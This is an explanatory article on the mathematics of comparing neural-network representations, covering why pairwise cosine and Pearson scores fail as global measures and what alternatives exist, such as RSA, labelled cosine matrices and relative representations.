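# Why cosine similarity and Pearson correlation fail to compare learned representations globally in nonlinear models

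## What is compared when two learned representations are compared?

A learned representation is the collection of vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that a trained machine-learning model computes from its inputs on the way to an output. Researchers compare representations to find out whether two models, or two parts of one model, have extracted the same structure from data. Two common tools are cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Each takes two vectors and returns one number between −1 and 1. But a representation usually contains thousands of vectors, and comparing them two at a time may not show whether two representations agree.

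### From inputs to a table of numbers

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it to the next. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) write a network with L layers as f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, where the small circle means that the output of one function becomes the input of the next. After any given layer, each input (a photograph, a sentence) has become a vector of d numbers, one for each unit, or neuron, of that layer. These vectors lie in the layer's latent space, whose dimension d is rarely small. For example, the embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turn a whole text or image into one vector of 512, 768 or 2,560 numbers.

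Running n inputs through the model and stacking the layer's output vectors as rows gives the representation matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Row i holds the vector for input i, and column j holds the activity of unit j across all n inputs. X therefore depends on the layer, the model and the set of inputs. Two image models might agree on photographs of dogs but differ on X-rays. A central point of *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) is that the analyst's choice and grouping of inputs are part of what is being compared.

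Hidden layers are difficult to compare mainly because their units, unlike outputs, have no fixed correspondence between models. In two classifiers with the same classes, the third output is the score for the same class in both, so the outputs can be compared directly, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. Training usually starts from random weights, and which hidden unit ends up with which role is partly chance, so the third unit in one model need not match the third unit in another.

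### Rows, columns and whole tables

People use the phrase "comparing representations" for three tasks, which draw on different parts of the table.

Comparing two inputs inside one model means comparing two rows of X. A document search does this when it ranks texts by the cosine between each text's vector and the query's vector. Both rows come from the same layer, so coordinate 5 is the same unit in both, whether or not the angle between them is a good measure of meaning.

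In the simplest case, comparing two features means comparing two columns, each with one entry per input. Columns from different models match up entry by entry as long as both models received the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) took five versions of the language model GPT-2 and computed the Pearson correlation of each neuron in one of them with every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron, it kept the highest correlation and subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly rotating the other model's layer. Without that subtraction, the result would be hard to interpret, because the best of many correlations can be high even when no neuron has a true counterpart. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a smaller follow-up on 5 million tokens, labelled a neuron universal if this excess correlation was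 above 0.5.

Comparing two whole representations means comparing two tables, X of size n by d₁ and Y of size n by d₂, taken from different models or from different layers of one model. The cosine between row i of X and row i of Y is undefined if d₁ and d₂ differ, and it may be meaningless even if they are equal.

Jha and colleagues ran this naive comparison as a baseline. They took five text-embedding models, all with 768 coordinates, and measured the cosine between the vectors that two models assign to the same text. For seven of the ten pairs of models, the average cosine was within 0.04 of zero. When they ranked 8,192 candidate vectors by cosine for these pairs, the vector for the same text had an average rank of about 4,080 to 4,210, roughly what a random ordering would give. Yet both models in each pair place texts of similar meaning near each other, so the low cosines don't show that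 the models have nothing in common. The other three pairs had cosines of 0.38 to 0.68, and the right vector nearly always ranked first. These are the only pairs in which both models derive from BERT, an earlier language model, and their cosines are probably higher because both models inherited part of their coordinate system from it.

Comparing whole tables therefore takes more care than comparing rows, but researchers have several reasons to do it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks of the same design learn similar representations when training starts from different random weights, which layers of two different designs correspond, and how much the training data matters.

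Others want to move tools such as probes from one model to another. A probe is a direction in latent space whose dot product with a hidden vector indicates whether some concept is present. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between language models from three families. A probe from one model does not work directly in another because the dimensions and coordinates of their latent spaces differ. They fitted a linear map between the two spaces on neutral text, without labels for the concept, and the transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance performance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also used linear maps to transfer steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden state to change its behaviour, in this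 case the language of its replies.

Neuroscience gives another reason to compare representations. A table of brain recordings has the same form as X, with stimuli as rows and recording sites as columns, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that representations in networks and brains partly agree. Nobody would expect recording site 12 to correspond to unit 12 of a network, so the lack of shared coordinates is obvious here. Two networks of equal width also lack shared coordinates, but this is easier to overlook.

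### Paired rows, and two meanings of "global"

In all these examples, row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same input. Most measures assume this pairing, but the paired inputs need not be identical. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions.

In an unpaired comparison, the two sets of inputs have no known correspondence, so only the shapes of the two clouds of vectors can be compared. This is harder because two perfectly round clouds fit over each other in any orientation, and their shape doesn't show which points match. Real clouds are lopsided enough to help match them. Jha and colleagues trained a nonlinear translator between embedding spaces on two separate sets of a million texts each, with no matched examples. For the seven pairs of models whose raw cosines were near zero,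 translated vectors reached cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 with their true counterparts. The raw cosines had therefore failed to detect a relation between the spaces, though how much of the agreement after translation comes from the translator's flexibility is a separate question.

The word "global" has two meanings in this field. A comparison can be global in the sense that it uses the whole set of vectors, whereas a pairwise score uses only two. The other meaning concerns distance. In *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, de Silva and Tenenbaum call a method local if it tries to keep nearby points near, and global if it also tries to keep faraway points far.

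A comparison can be global in one sense but not the other. For example, an analyst could find the ten nearest neighbours of every input in X and in Y and average the overlap. This uses all n points but ignores how distant clusters lie relative to one another. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) makes this distinction between neighbourhood measures and measures built on all pairs of points. The case against pairwise scores relies on both senses, because two vectors are too few and a score that works for close neighbours may be misleading for distant points.

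### Which differences should not count?

The coordinates of a hidden layer are partly accidental, so a sensible measure should ignore some differences between X and Y. A measure s is invariant to a kind of transformation if s(X, Y) stays the same whenever X, Y or both undergo a transformation of that kind. The table orders four kinds from mild to drastic and shows what an example of each does to three inputs' vectors, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1).

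| Transformation | Example | a, b and c become | What always survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | swap the two coordinates | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | lengths, angles and the individual units |
| Orthogonal map | rotate by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0, 1.41) | lengths and angles |
| Invertible linear map | add the second coordinate to the first | (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) | sums and straight lines: c is still a + b |
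| Nonlinear reparametrisation | multiply the second coordinate by 2 to the power of the first | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) | different points stay different, but c is no longer a + b |

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map. Nonlinear reparametrisations fall outside all three classes. Each change in the table can be undone exactly, so it loses no information about the inputs. Even the mildest change, the swap, upsets a naive comparison because it puts the new vector for a at a right angle to the old one.

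Uniform scaling and shifts of the origin are separate from the ladder, but they matter in practice. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

There is an algebraic argument that a similarity measure should be invariant to at least invertible linear maps. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W is a matrix of weights, β a vector of constants and σ a fixed nonlinear function. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, concludes that a hidden layer's coordinates are fixed only up to an invertible linear map, and that raw coordinates from two networks are in general not comparable.

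Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but disagree with the conclusion. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, and networks from different random starts tend to have similar directions of largest variance, so the stretch is not entirely accidental. They therefore prefer invariance to orthogonal maps and uniform scaling. Their argument is consistent with the algebra, which identifies versions of a network that would compute the same function but does not show how often training would produce each one.

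Theory suggests that the transformations a comparison should ignore depend on how a model was trained. According to results summarised in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026), contrastive training, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart, determines latent vectors up to an orthogonal map. Training to predict a label or the next word with the usual cross-entropy loss determines them only up to an invertible linear map.

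More invariance is not always better, because a measure cannot distinguish two representations if it ignores a transformation that turns one into the other. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors designed so that each axis represents a scale, such as dark to bright. Even a rotation destroys the meaning of these axes, so a measure that ignores rotations would be the wrong choice.

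### Nonlinear models and the claim under examination

The function σ makes a network nonlinear, which lets it bend its inputs. Without σ, two successive layers with weights W₁ and W₂ would be equivalent to one layer with weights W₁W₂, and a network of any depth could only stretch, rotate, flatten and shift its inputs.

In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses an input to a latent vector and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. If we transform the latent space by any invertible function φ and the decoder first applies the inverse of φ, the reconstructions are identical, provided the decoder is flexible enough to include this extra step.

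Bending matters because of the manifold hypothesis, the widely held view that real data fill only a thin, possibly curved, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) inside the space of all possible inputs. For example, de Silva and Tenenbaum generated 2,000 images of a face, each a list of 16,384 numbers, by varying only the pose and the distance from the camera, so the images lie on a two-dimensional surface. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models trained on similar data supply different coordinates for approximately the same surface, much as two map projections do for the Earth. On that view, models may represent the same surface even when angles and straight-line distances differ between their latent spaces.

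The claim that cosine similarity and Pearson correlation fail as global comparisons can now be set out in steps:

1. Both are pairwise scores. Each application takes two vectors and leaves out how they lie relative to all the others.
2. Between the latent spaces of two models, they presuppose shared coordinates: entry j must stand for the same thing in both vectors. Correlating columns over shared inputs avoids this, but then it presupposes that single units are the right things to match.
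3. Cosine similarity also presupposes one fixed inner product, the rule that gives a space its lengths and angles, for the whole latent space.
4. A nonlinear model need not supply either shared coordinates or a single appropriate inner product. Training may leave the coordinates open, and on a curved surface the appropriate rule for lengths and angles can change from place to place.
5. A high or low score is therefore not enough to establish that two representations agree or disagree as wholes.

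The words "need not" in the fourth step matter because plain cosine can still match texts between nonlinear models. Between the BERT-based models of Jha and colleagues, which are nonlinear, it picked out the right text at least 99 times in 100.

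## What do cosine similarity and Pearson correlation measure?

Both measures are built on the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Pearson correlation first subtracts from each vector the mean of its own entries, ū or v̄:

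r(u, v) = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / (√Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · √Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²)

This is the first formula with uᵢ − ū in place of uᵢ and vᵢ − v̄ in place of vᵢ. Pearson correlation is therefore the cosine similarity of the mean-centred vectors (van Dongen and Enright, 2012, *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*).

Centring can change the sign of the similarity. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a positive cosine, 0.71, because all their entries are positive. After centring they become (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are exact opposites, so the Pearson correlation is −1.

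Geometrically, subtracting the mean removes the part of a vector that lies along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). If m(u) is the cosine between u and that direction, then

r(u, v) = (cos(u, v) − m(u)m(v)) / √((1 − m(u)²)(1 − m(v)²))

Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derived an equivalent formula for vectors without negative entries. Because the formula depends on m(u) and m(v), no single conversion from cosine to correlation works for every pair of vectors. They applied it to 24 information scientists, each represented by a vector of zeros and ones showing which of 279 papers cited them. A correlation of zero corresponded to a cosine anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.22, depending on how often the two people were cited.

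Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are equal when the entries of each vector have a mean of zero. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) found in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* that the means are close to zero in three popular sets of 300-dimensional word vectors. Only 0.03 per cent of the words had an absolute mean above 0.05, and the two measures agreed equally well with human ratings of word similarity.

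The means are not always so small. Max-pooling, a common way to turn word vectors into a sentence vector, keeps the largest value in each coordinate across the words of the sentence. This pushes the means above zero, and *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (Zhelezniak, Shen and colleagues, 2019) found that Pearson then did considerably better than cosine. Image networks have a similar problem, because average activation differs from layer to layer. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured how predictably a layer responds when the input image turns by 90 degrees. Scores based on cosine had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson, so much of the variation in the cosine scores may have come from the activation level.

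### Pearson correlation has two uses

Pearson correlation can compare either two rows or two columns of a representation matrix. The formula is the same in both cases, but it averages over different entries.

Correlating two rows across their coordinates measures how alike two inputs are. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues describe this as treating a word vector as 300 observations of one random variable. Neuroscientists do something similar in representational similarity analysis, which records how different the brain's responses are for every pair of stimuli. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), the most common measure of difference is 1 minus the correlation across neurons or voxels (small volumes of a brain scan).

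Correlating two columns across inputs measures how alike two neurons or features are. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts and correlated their units over the ImageNet validation images. They chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. They matched each first-layer unit in one network with the most correlated unit in another. The correlations of these pairs ranged from nearly 1, an almost exact match, down to about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart.

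The second use is closer to what statisticians designed the measure for, which is correlating two variables, such as height and weight, over a sample of people. In this use, the units are the variables and the inputs are the sample. Treating coordinates as the sample is harder to justify, because rotating the latent space replaces all the coordinates with new ones.

### Which changes leave the scores alone?

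Cosine similarity does not change when either vector is multiplied by a positive number, or when the same rotation or reflection is applied to both. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so (Qu)·(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u·v. Setting v = u shows that lengths are also unchanged.

This is useful because training often gives a space a random orientation. *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that word vectors are oriented randomly in each training run, so studies of their stability rely on quantities such as the cosine between two word vectors from the same run. The argument assumes that both vectors undergo the same rotation, so it does not apply to vectors from two different models.

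Pearson correlation across coordinates can change when both vectors are rotated together, because centring removes each vector's component along the all-ones direction and a rotation can change that component. The vectors u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Each has a mean of 1/3, so centring gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The centred vectors have a dot product of −1/3 and each has a squared length of 2/3, so r = −0.5.

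If we rotate the space so that u becomes (1, −1, 0)/√2 and v becomes (1, 1, −2)/√6, the vectors stay at right angles and their cosine is still 0. The entries of each new vector add up to zero, so centring doesn't change them, and r equals the cosine. The rotation has changed the correlation from −0.5 to 0 without changing any length or angle.

Shifting the origin affects both measures. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the original u and v gives (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0.71 and whose correlation is 0.5. A table in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists Pearson correlation between rows as invariant to both orthogonal maps and shifts, but these examples show that neither invariance holds in general. Pearson correlation does stay the same under orthogonal maps that keep the all-ones direction in place, such as a reordering of the coordinates, and under shifts that add the same constant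 to every coordinate.

How much this matters depends on the model. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* that single coordinates have no special meaning in the last hidden layer of a language model. If so, a score that changes under rotation is partly arbitrary. The arbitrary part is often tiny. A randomly oriented vector with 768 coordinates typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the all-ones direction, so the correction m(u)m(v) is about 0.001. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven datasets. Switching between cosine and Pearson never changed the rank correlation with human labels by more than 0.0002.

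Rotation is a bigger problem for correlation across inputs. Suppose two models have the same two units, x₁ and x₂, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other model. If we rotate the second model's space by 45 degrees, its units become (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and no unit in one model has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in the other. When a rotation mixes more units, the highest correlation can be much lower. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) states the general result that a rotation mixes several old units into each new one, which changes the correlations between matched units.

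*On the Convergent Properties of Word Embedding Methods* (2016) matched the columns of separately trained word vectors one to one. The matched columns had a correlation of 21.6 per cent for GloVe and 19.5 per cent for skip-gram. These values may be low because the spaces are rotated copies of each other, but spaces that really differ would also give low values.

The table collects these properties. "Rescaling" means multiplying by a positive number.

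| Score | Unchanged by | Usually changed by |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two rows | rescaling either vector; rotating both together | shifting the origin; stretching some coordinates more than others |
| Pearson across coordinates (two rows) | rescaling either vector; adding one constant to all its entries | rotating the space; most shifts of the origin; uneven stretching |
| Pearson across inputs (two columns) | rescaling either unit; adding a constant to its activations | rotating either model's space; choosing other inputs |

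### Zero correlation does not mean unrelated

Pearson correlation detects only linear dependence, that is, how well a straight line describes the relation between two lists of numbers. Suppose one neuron's activation x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 over the inputs, and another neuron computes y = x². Anyone who knows x knows y exactly. Yet the covariance, which is the numerator of r up to a constant factor, is

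E[xy] − E[x]E[y] = E[x³] − E[x]E[x²] = 0 − 0 · 1/3 = 0

where E stands for the average over inputs. So r = 0. On the right half of the range y rises with x, on the left half it falls, and the two halves cancel.

The result also depends on the inputs. If the inputs only produce values of x between 0 and 1, the same two neurons have a correlation of 0.97. An analyst who tested only these inputs would call the neurons near-duplicates, even though they appeared unrelated on the earlier set.

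The correlation r can be less than 1 even when y always rises with x. For example, r is 0.92 for y = x³ on the range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.92 could therefore come from an exact but curved relation or from a straight one with some noise. However, if x and y jointly follow a normal distribution (the two-dimensional bell curve), r describes their association completely, and r = 0 means that they are independent.

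Li and colleagues repeated their matching of neurons with mutual information to check whether this limitation had affected the results. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and it also captures curved relationships. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Correlation therefore seems to have missed little when comparing single units in networks of the same design, but this does not show whether two whole representations can be related nonlinearly.

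Outliers can also distort both measures. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues found that GloVe vectors contain a few very large entries, which can dominate the sums in both formulas. They switched to Spearman correlation, which replaces each entry with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks. Agreement with human ratings on SimLex-999, a word-similarity benchmark, rose from 40.8 to 46.0, where 100 is perfect. The switch made almost no difference for word2vec vectors, which have fewer outliers.

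### Cosine and distance on the unit sphere

Many models scale their output vectors to length 1, which places them on the surface of a sphere. For two such vectors,

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

and therefore 1 − cos(u, v) = ½‖u − v‖². The higher the cosine, the shorter the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, draws the practical conclusion that both measures rank the neighbours of any point identically on the sphere. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* tells developers the same about the company's text embeddings, which have length 1. The identity also holds for Pearson correlation if we centre the vectors before scaling them.

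Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank vectors differently when the vectors have different lengths. For example, (10, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with (1, 0) but is about 9 units away from it, while (1, 0.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 and is 0.5 units away.

The quantity 1 − cos, often called cosine distance, is not a true distance even for unit vectors, because it violates the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For two vectors at right angles, 1 − cos is 1. Going through a third vector halfway between them takes two 45-degree steps of about 0.293 each, for a total of only 0.586. Van Dongen and Enright show that the angle and the square root of 1 − cos both obey the inequality. All three measures rank neighbours in the same order, so the violation does not change which neighbours a search returns, but it matters when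 someone adds up or compares distances across a space.

### Why cosine works for ranking neighbours

*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) traces the use of cosine similarity to the vector space model of text retrieval, where each coordinate counts how often one word occurs in a document. Repeating a document's text doubles every count but doesn't change the topic, so a measure that ignores vector length makes sense.

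Pearson correlation was a less natural fit for such data. Egghe and Leydesdorff describe a dispute among information scientists over which measure to use to compare authors cited by the same papers. One objection to Pearson was its sensitivity to zeros. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a correlation of −1, but adding two coordinates in which both are zero raises it to 0.64. The cosine is 0.8 in both cases. Similarly, adding dictionary words that neither document contains could turn a negative correlation between two documents positive.

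The original justification for cosine similarity relied on coordinates being word counts, so it does not carry over to neural networks. Training often provides a different justification. In contrastive training, the model typically scales its vectors to length 1, and the loss falls when matching texts have a higher dot product than non-matching texts. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine, so training directly improves the ranking that a search will later use. Bouhsine argues that the scaling has to be part of training because scaling the vectors afterwards cannot remove accidental stretching of the coordinates.

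Parupudi's results mostly support this explanation. On ten encoders whose vectors vary in many directions, nearly all of them trained contrastively, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with human labels. On nine encoders with much of their variance in a few directions, mostly plain language models, the best alternative improved on it by 0.055. Removing the ten dominant directions from those nine raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 87 per cent, whereas removing ten random directions had little effect. Training doesn't fully predict which group an encoder belongs to, since the embedding model E5-Mistral was trained contrastively but fell into the second group.

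Ranking texts by similarity is also easier than measuring how similar they are. A search succeeds if the right text has a higher cosine with the query than the other candidates, whatever the values are. In GPT-2, two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996, so a cosine of 0.9 is below average for unrelated text, though it would suggest a close match in many embedding models.

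## Why do scores for pairs of vectors not add up to a comparison of two representations?

Averaging the cosine between row i of X and row i of Y over all inputs is a poor way to compare two models, because the average depends on axes that the models do not share. Comparing the averages or histograms of the distances between inputs inside each model is also inadequate, because pooling the distances discards which inputs are close to each other.

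### No shared axes

Rotating a two-coordinate representation by 90 degrees turns each vector (p, q) into (−q, p). The dot product of the old and new vectors is −pq + qp = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0 for every input. Yet the rotation preserves all vector lengths and all distances and angles between inputs.

If one representation is a copy of another with every vector rotated by an angle θ, the cosine between the two vectors for each input is cos θ. Two representations with identical relations among their own vectors can therefore have any average cosine from −1 (a half-turn) to 1 (no rotation). An average of exactly 1 means that the two vectors for every input point in the same direction. A high average below 1 may not show that the representations agree, because if both models' vectors cluster around the same direction, vectors for different inputs also score high.

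If the two representations have different widths, padding the shorter vectors with zeros makes the cosine computable, but the result depends on the arbitrary order of the coordinates.

Real models show the same effect. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared two published sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 shared words. A word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. They also trained autoencoders five times from different random starts and passed vectors from one run's encoder to another run's decoder. This raised the mean squared reconstruction error, averaged over four image datasets, from 1.58 to 100.56.

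### Averages and histograms lose the arrangement

Distances between inputs inside one model do not depend on the orientation of its axes. However, a list of distances can fail to determine the arrangement of the points. Consider two sets of points on a line:

{0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17} and {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17}

Two different sets of six points on a line can have the same 15 pairwise distances. In one example, the distances in both sets are the whole numbers from 1 to 13, plus 16 and 17, each occurring once, so every average or histogram of the distances is identical. But the gaps between neighbouring points, from left to right, are 1, 3, 6, 2, 5 in one set and 1, 7, 3, 2, 4 in the other, so no shift or reflection makes the two sets coincide.

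Crystallographers met this problem early because X-ray images of a crystal depend on the differences between its atoms' positions. In *Homometric Structures*, Patterson (1939) described structures that have the same set of interatomic distances but are neither identical nor mirror images. In the same year, S. Piccard published a supposed proof that this cannot happen for sets of whole numbers whose differences are all distinct. *A counterexample to a theorem of S. Piccard* (1977) refuted it.

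Such cases are exceptions. *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* proves that the distances nearly always determine the shape of a set in m dimensions if it has at least m + 2 points. This result gives only limited support to histograms, because they group the exact distances into bins. An average reduces the distances to one number.

Even the exact list of distances does not show which input lies where. If a second model swapped the positions of the dog and truck photographs, one for one, the list would stay the same, even though the dogs might now lie among the cars.

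### A labelled matrix of cosines keeps the arrangement

Pairwise scores can be used to compare two representations if we record which pair of inputs each score belongs to. If we scale every row of X to length 1 and compute G = XXᵀ, the entry Gᵢⱼ is the cosine between the vectors for inputs i and j. If Y, scaled in the same way, gives the same matrix, then Y is a rotated or reflected copy of X.

To see why, take any weights c₁, …, cₙ and add up the weighted rows of X. The squared length of the sum is

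‖c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ‖² = Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼGᵢⱼ

which depends only on the weights and G. The same weighted sum of Y's rows therefore has the same length. In particular, if a weighted sum is zero in X, it is also zero in Y, so sending each xᵢ to yᵢ defines a consistent linear map. This map preserves all lengths, which makes it an orthogonal map, and Y = XQ for some orthogonal matrix Q. If the widths differ, we can add columns of zeros to the narrower table. This is harmless here because it does not change any dot product within that table.

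A labelled matrix of Euclidean distances likewise determines unscaled vectors up to an orthogonal transformation Q, but it does not fix the origin. For 1,000 inputs, either matrix covers 499,500 different pairs. Procrustes analysis uses the same idea by searching for Q directly, and centred kernel alignment compares two matrices of dot products.

Pairwise scores can support a global comparison if the analyst keeps track of which pair each score belongs to and the dot product is the right inner product for both spaces. The second condition can fail, for example, when one model stretches a coordinate that the other does not. Their cosine matrices then differ, even though the stretch can be undone exactly.

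### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares labelled matrices of distances. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) characterise each brain region or model with one such matrix. The analyst then correlates the matching entries of two matrices.

For example, suppose model A has one coordinate and puts a dog at 0, a cat at 1, a car at 5 and a truck at 7. Model B has two coordinates and puts the dog at (0, 0), the cat at (3, 0), the car at (0, 4) and the truck at (0, 6). Model C uses the same four points as B but exchanges the cat and the truck. The Euclidean distances are:

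| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| dog and car | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| dog and truck | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| cat and car | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| cat and truck | 6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| car and truck | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation between the columns for A and B is 0.83, so pairs of inputs that are farther apart in A tend to be farther apart in B. Between A and C, the correlation is −0.20. The columns for B and C contain the same distances in a different order, so histograms of the two would be identical.

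RSA never compares a vector from one system directly with a vector from another, so the systems can have different numbers of dimensions and even be of different types. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used RSA to relate brain scans, scalp electrical recordings and layers of an image network, all for the same 24 object conditions.

A perfect RSA score doesn't imply that the two distance matrices are equal. Spearman correlation only uses the order of the distances, so it can equal 1 even if no orthogonal map relates the representations. If the distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation across coordinates, rotating one of the spaces can also change the score.

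One theoretical reason to consider the whole distance matrix is that, according to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, it captures the information available in every linear projection of a representation. A linear decoder, such as a probe, reads out one of these projections. The result assumes that the analyst has first transformed the space so that noise is equally strong in all directions. This transformation amounts to choosing an inner product, so the result does not justify using raw distances in an arbitrary latent space.

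The main published criticism is about what people infer from a high score. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained another copy on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, whose position revealed the class. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between the classes in the first network.

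The copy learned to rely on the pixel. It classified marked images perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance. On marked images, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks, even though the copy and the ordinary network used different features. On unmarked images, the score was low.

Similar tricks worked with brain recordings. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a network trained on ordinary images did. For human recordings, the researchers did not fit the patch positions to the brain data. They only placed the pixels of related categories near each other, with animate categories closer to one another than to inanimate ones, for example. The resulting network scored as high as an ordinary one, while a network with random positions scored lower. Many natural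 image features also follow this hierarchy of categories. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in shape, colour and texture. A high score could therefore come from any of these features.

Dujmović and colleagues say their results do not discredit RSA itself, which they consider useful when one of the matrices comes from an explicit hypothesis, such as that brightness drives the responses. They also discuss the philosophical reply that the geometry is the representation. On that view, the pixel network represents marked images as the ordinary network does, and the high score is correct.

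This reply is reasonable if the question is only whether two tables of vectors agree. But the agreement disappeared on unmarked images, so even then the score describes only a particular set of inputs. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a workshop paper by the same group, calls for more studies that manipulate images in theoretically motivated ways. Such studies can expose a suspected cue, but finding one that nobody suspects is harder.

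### Relative representations

Moschella and colleagues use labelled cosines to build shared axes. They choose k inputs as anchors, run them through both models, and replace every vector x by its cosines with the anchors' vectors a₁, …, aₖ in the same model:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ))

These are k entries from one row of the labelled matrix. Entry j is now the similarity to anchor j in both models, and both lists have length k regardless of the widths of the latent spaces. An orthogonal map or a uniform rescaling of either space leaves the lists unchanged.

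If the anchors' vectors span the latent space, the list of cosines determines the direction of x, because each cosine gives one linear equation for the coordinates of the normalised vector. With fewer anchors than dimensions, the list does not fully determine the direction. The experiments are consistent with this. When the researchers combined four image encoders with classifiers trained on other encoders, scores fell most for classifiers trained on RexNet, the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors. On CIFAR-100, these combinations scored 53 to 60 out of 100, compared with 75 to 85 for the others.

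With 300 anchors, the average cosine between the FastText and Word2Vec vectors for the same word rose from 0.01 to 0.86. That increase would mean little if unrelated words also scored high, so the ranking of candidates is better evidence. The mean of 1 divided by the correct word's rank, which would be 1 if the correct word always came first, rose from 0.00 on the original vectors to 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other.

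The method also made it easier to combine parts of separately trained models. When autoencoders were trained on relative representations, swapping decoders between runs raised the error from 2.78 to 8.16. With ordinary vectors, the error rose to 100.56. A classifier trained on English product reviews scored 83 out of 100 on Spanish reviews processed by a separate Spanish encoder, compared with 44 without the method and 90 on English reviews. It scored only 66 on Japanese reviews.

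Once representations share axes, even the average cosine between matching rows can be a useful score for a whole model. Among about 2,000 networks trained to classify scientific papers, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher average cosine with a reference network that performed well.

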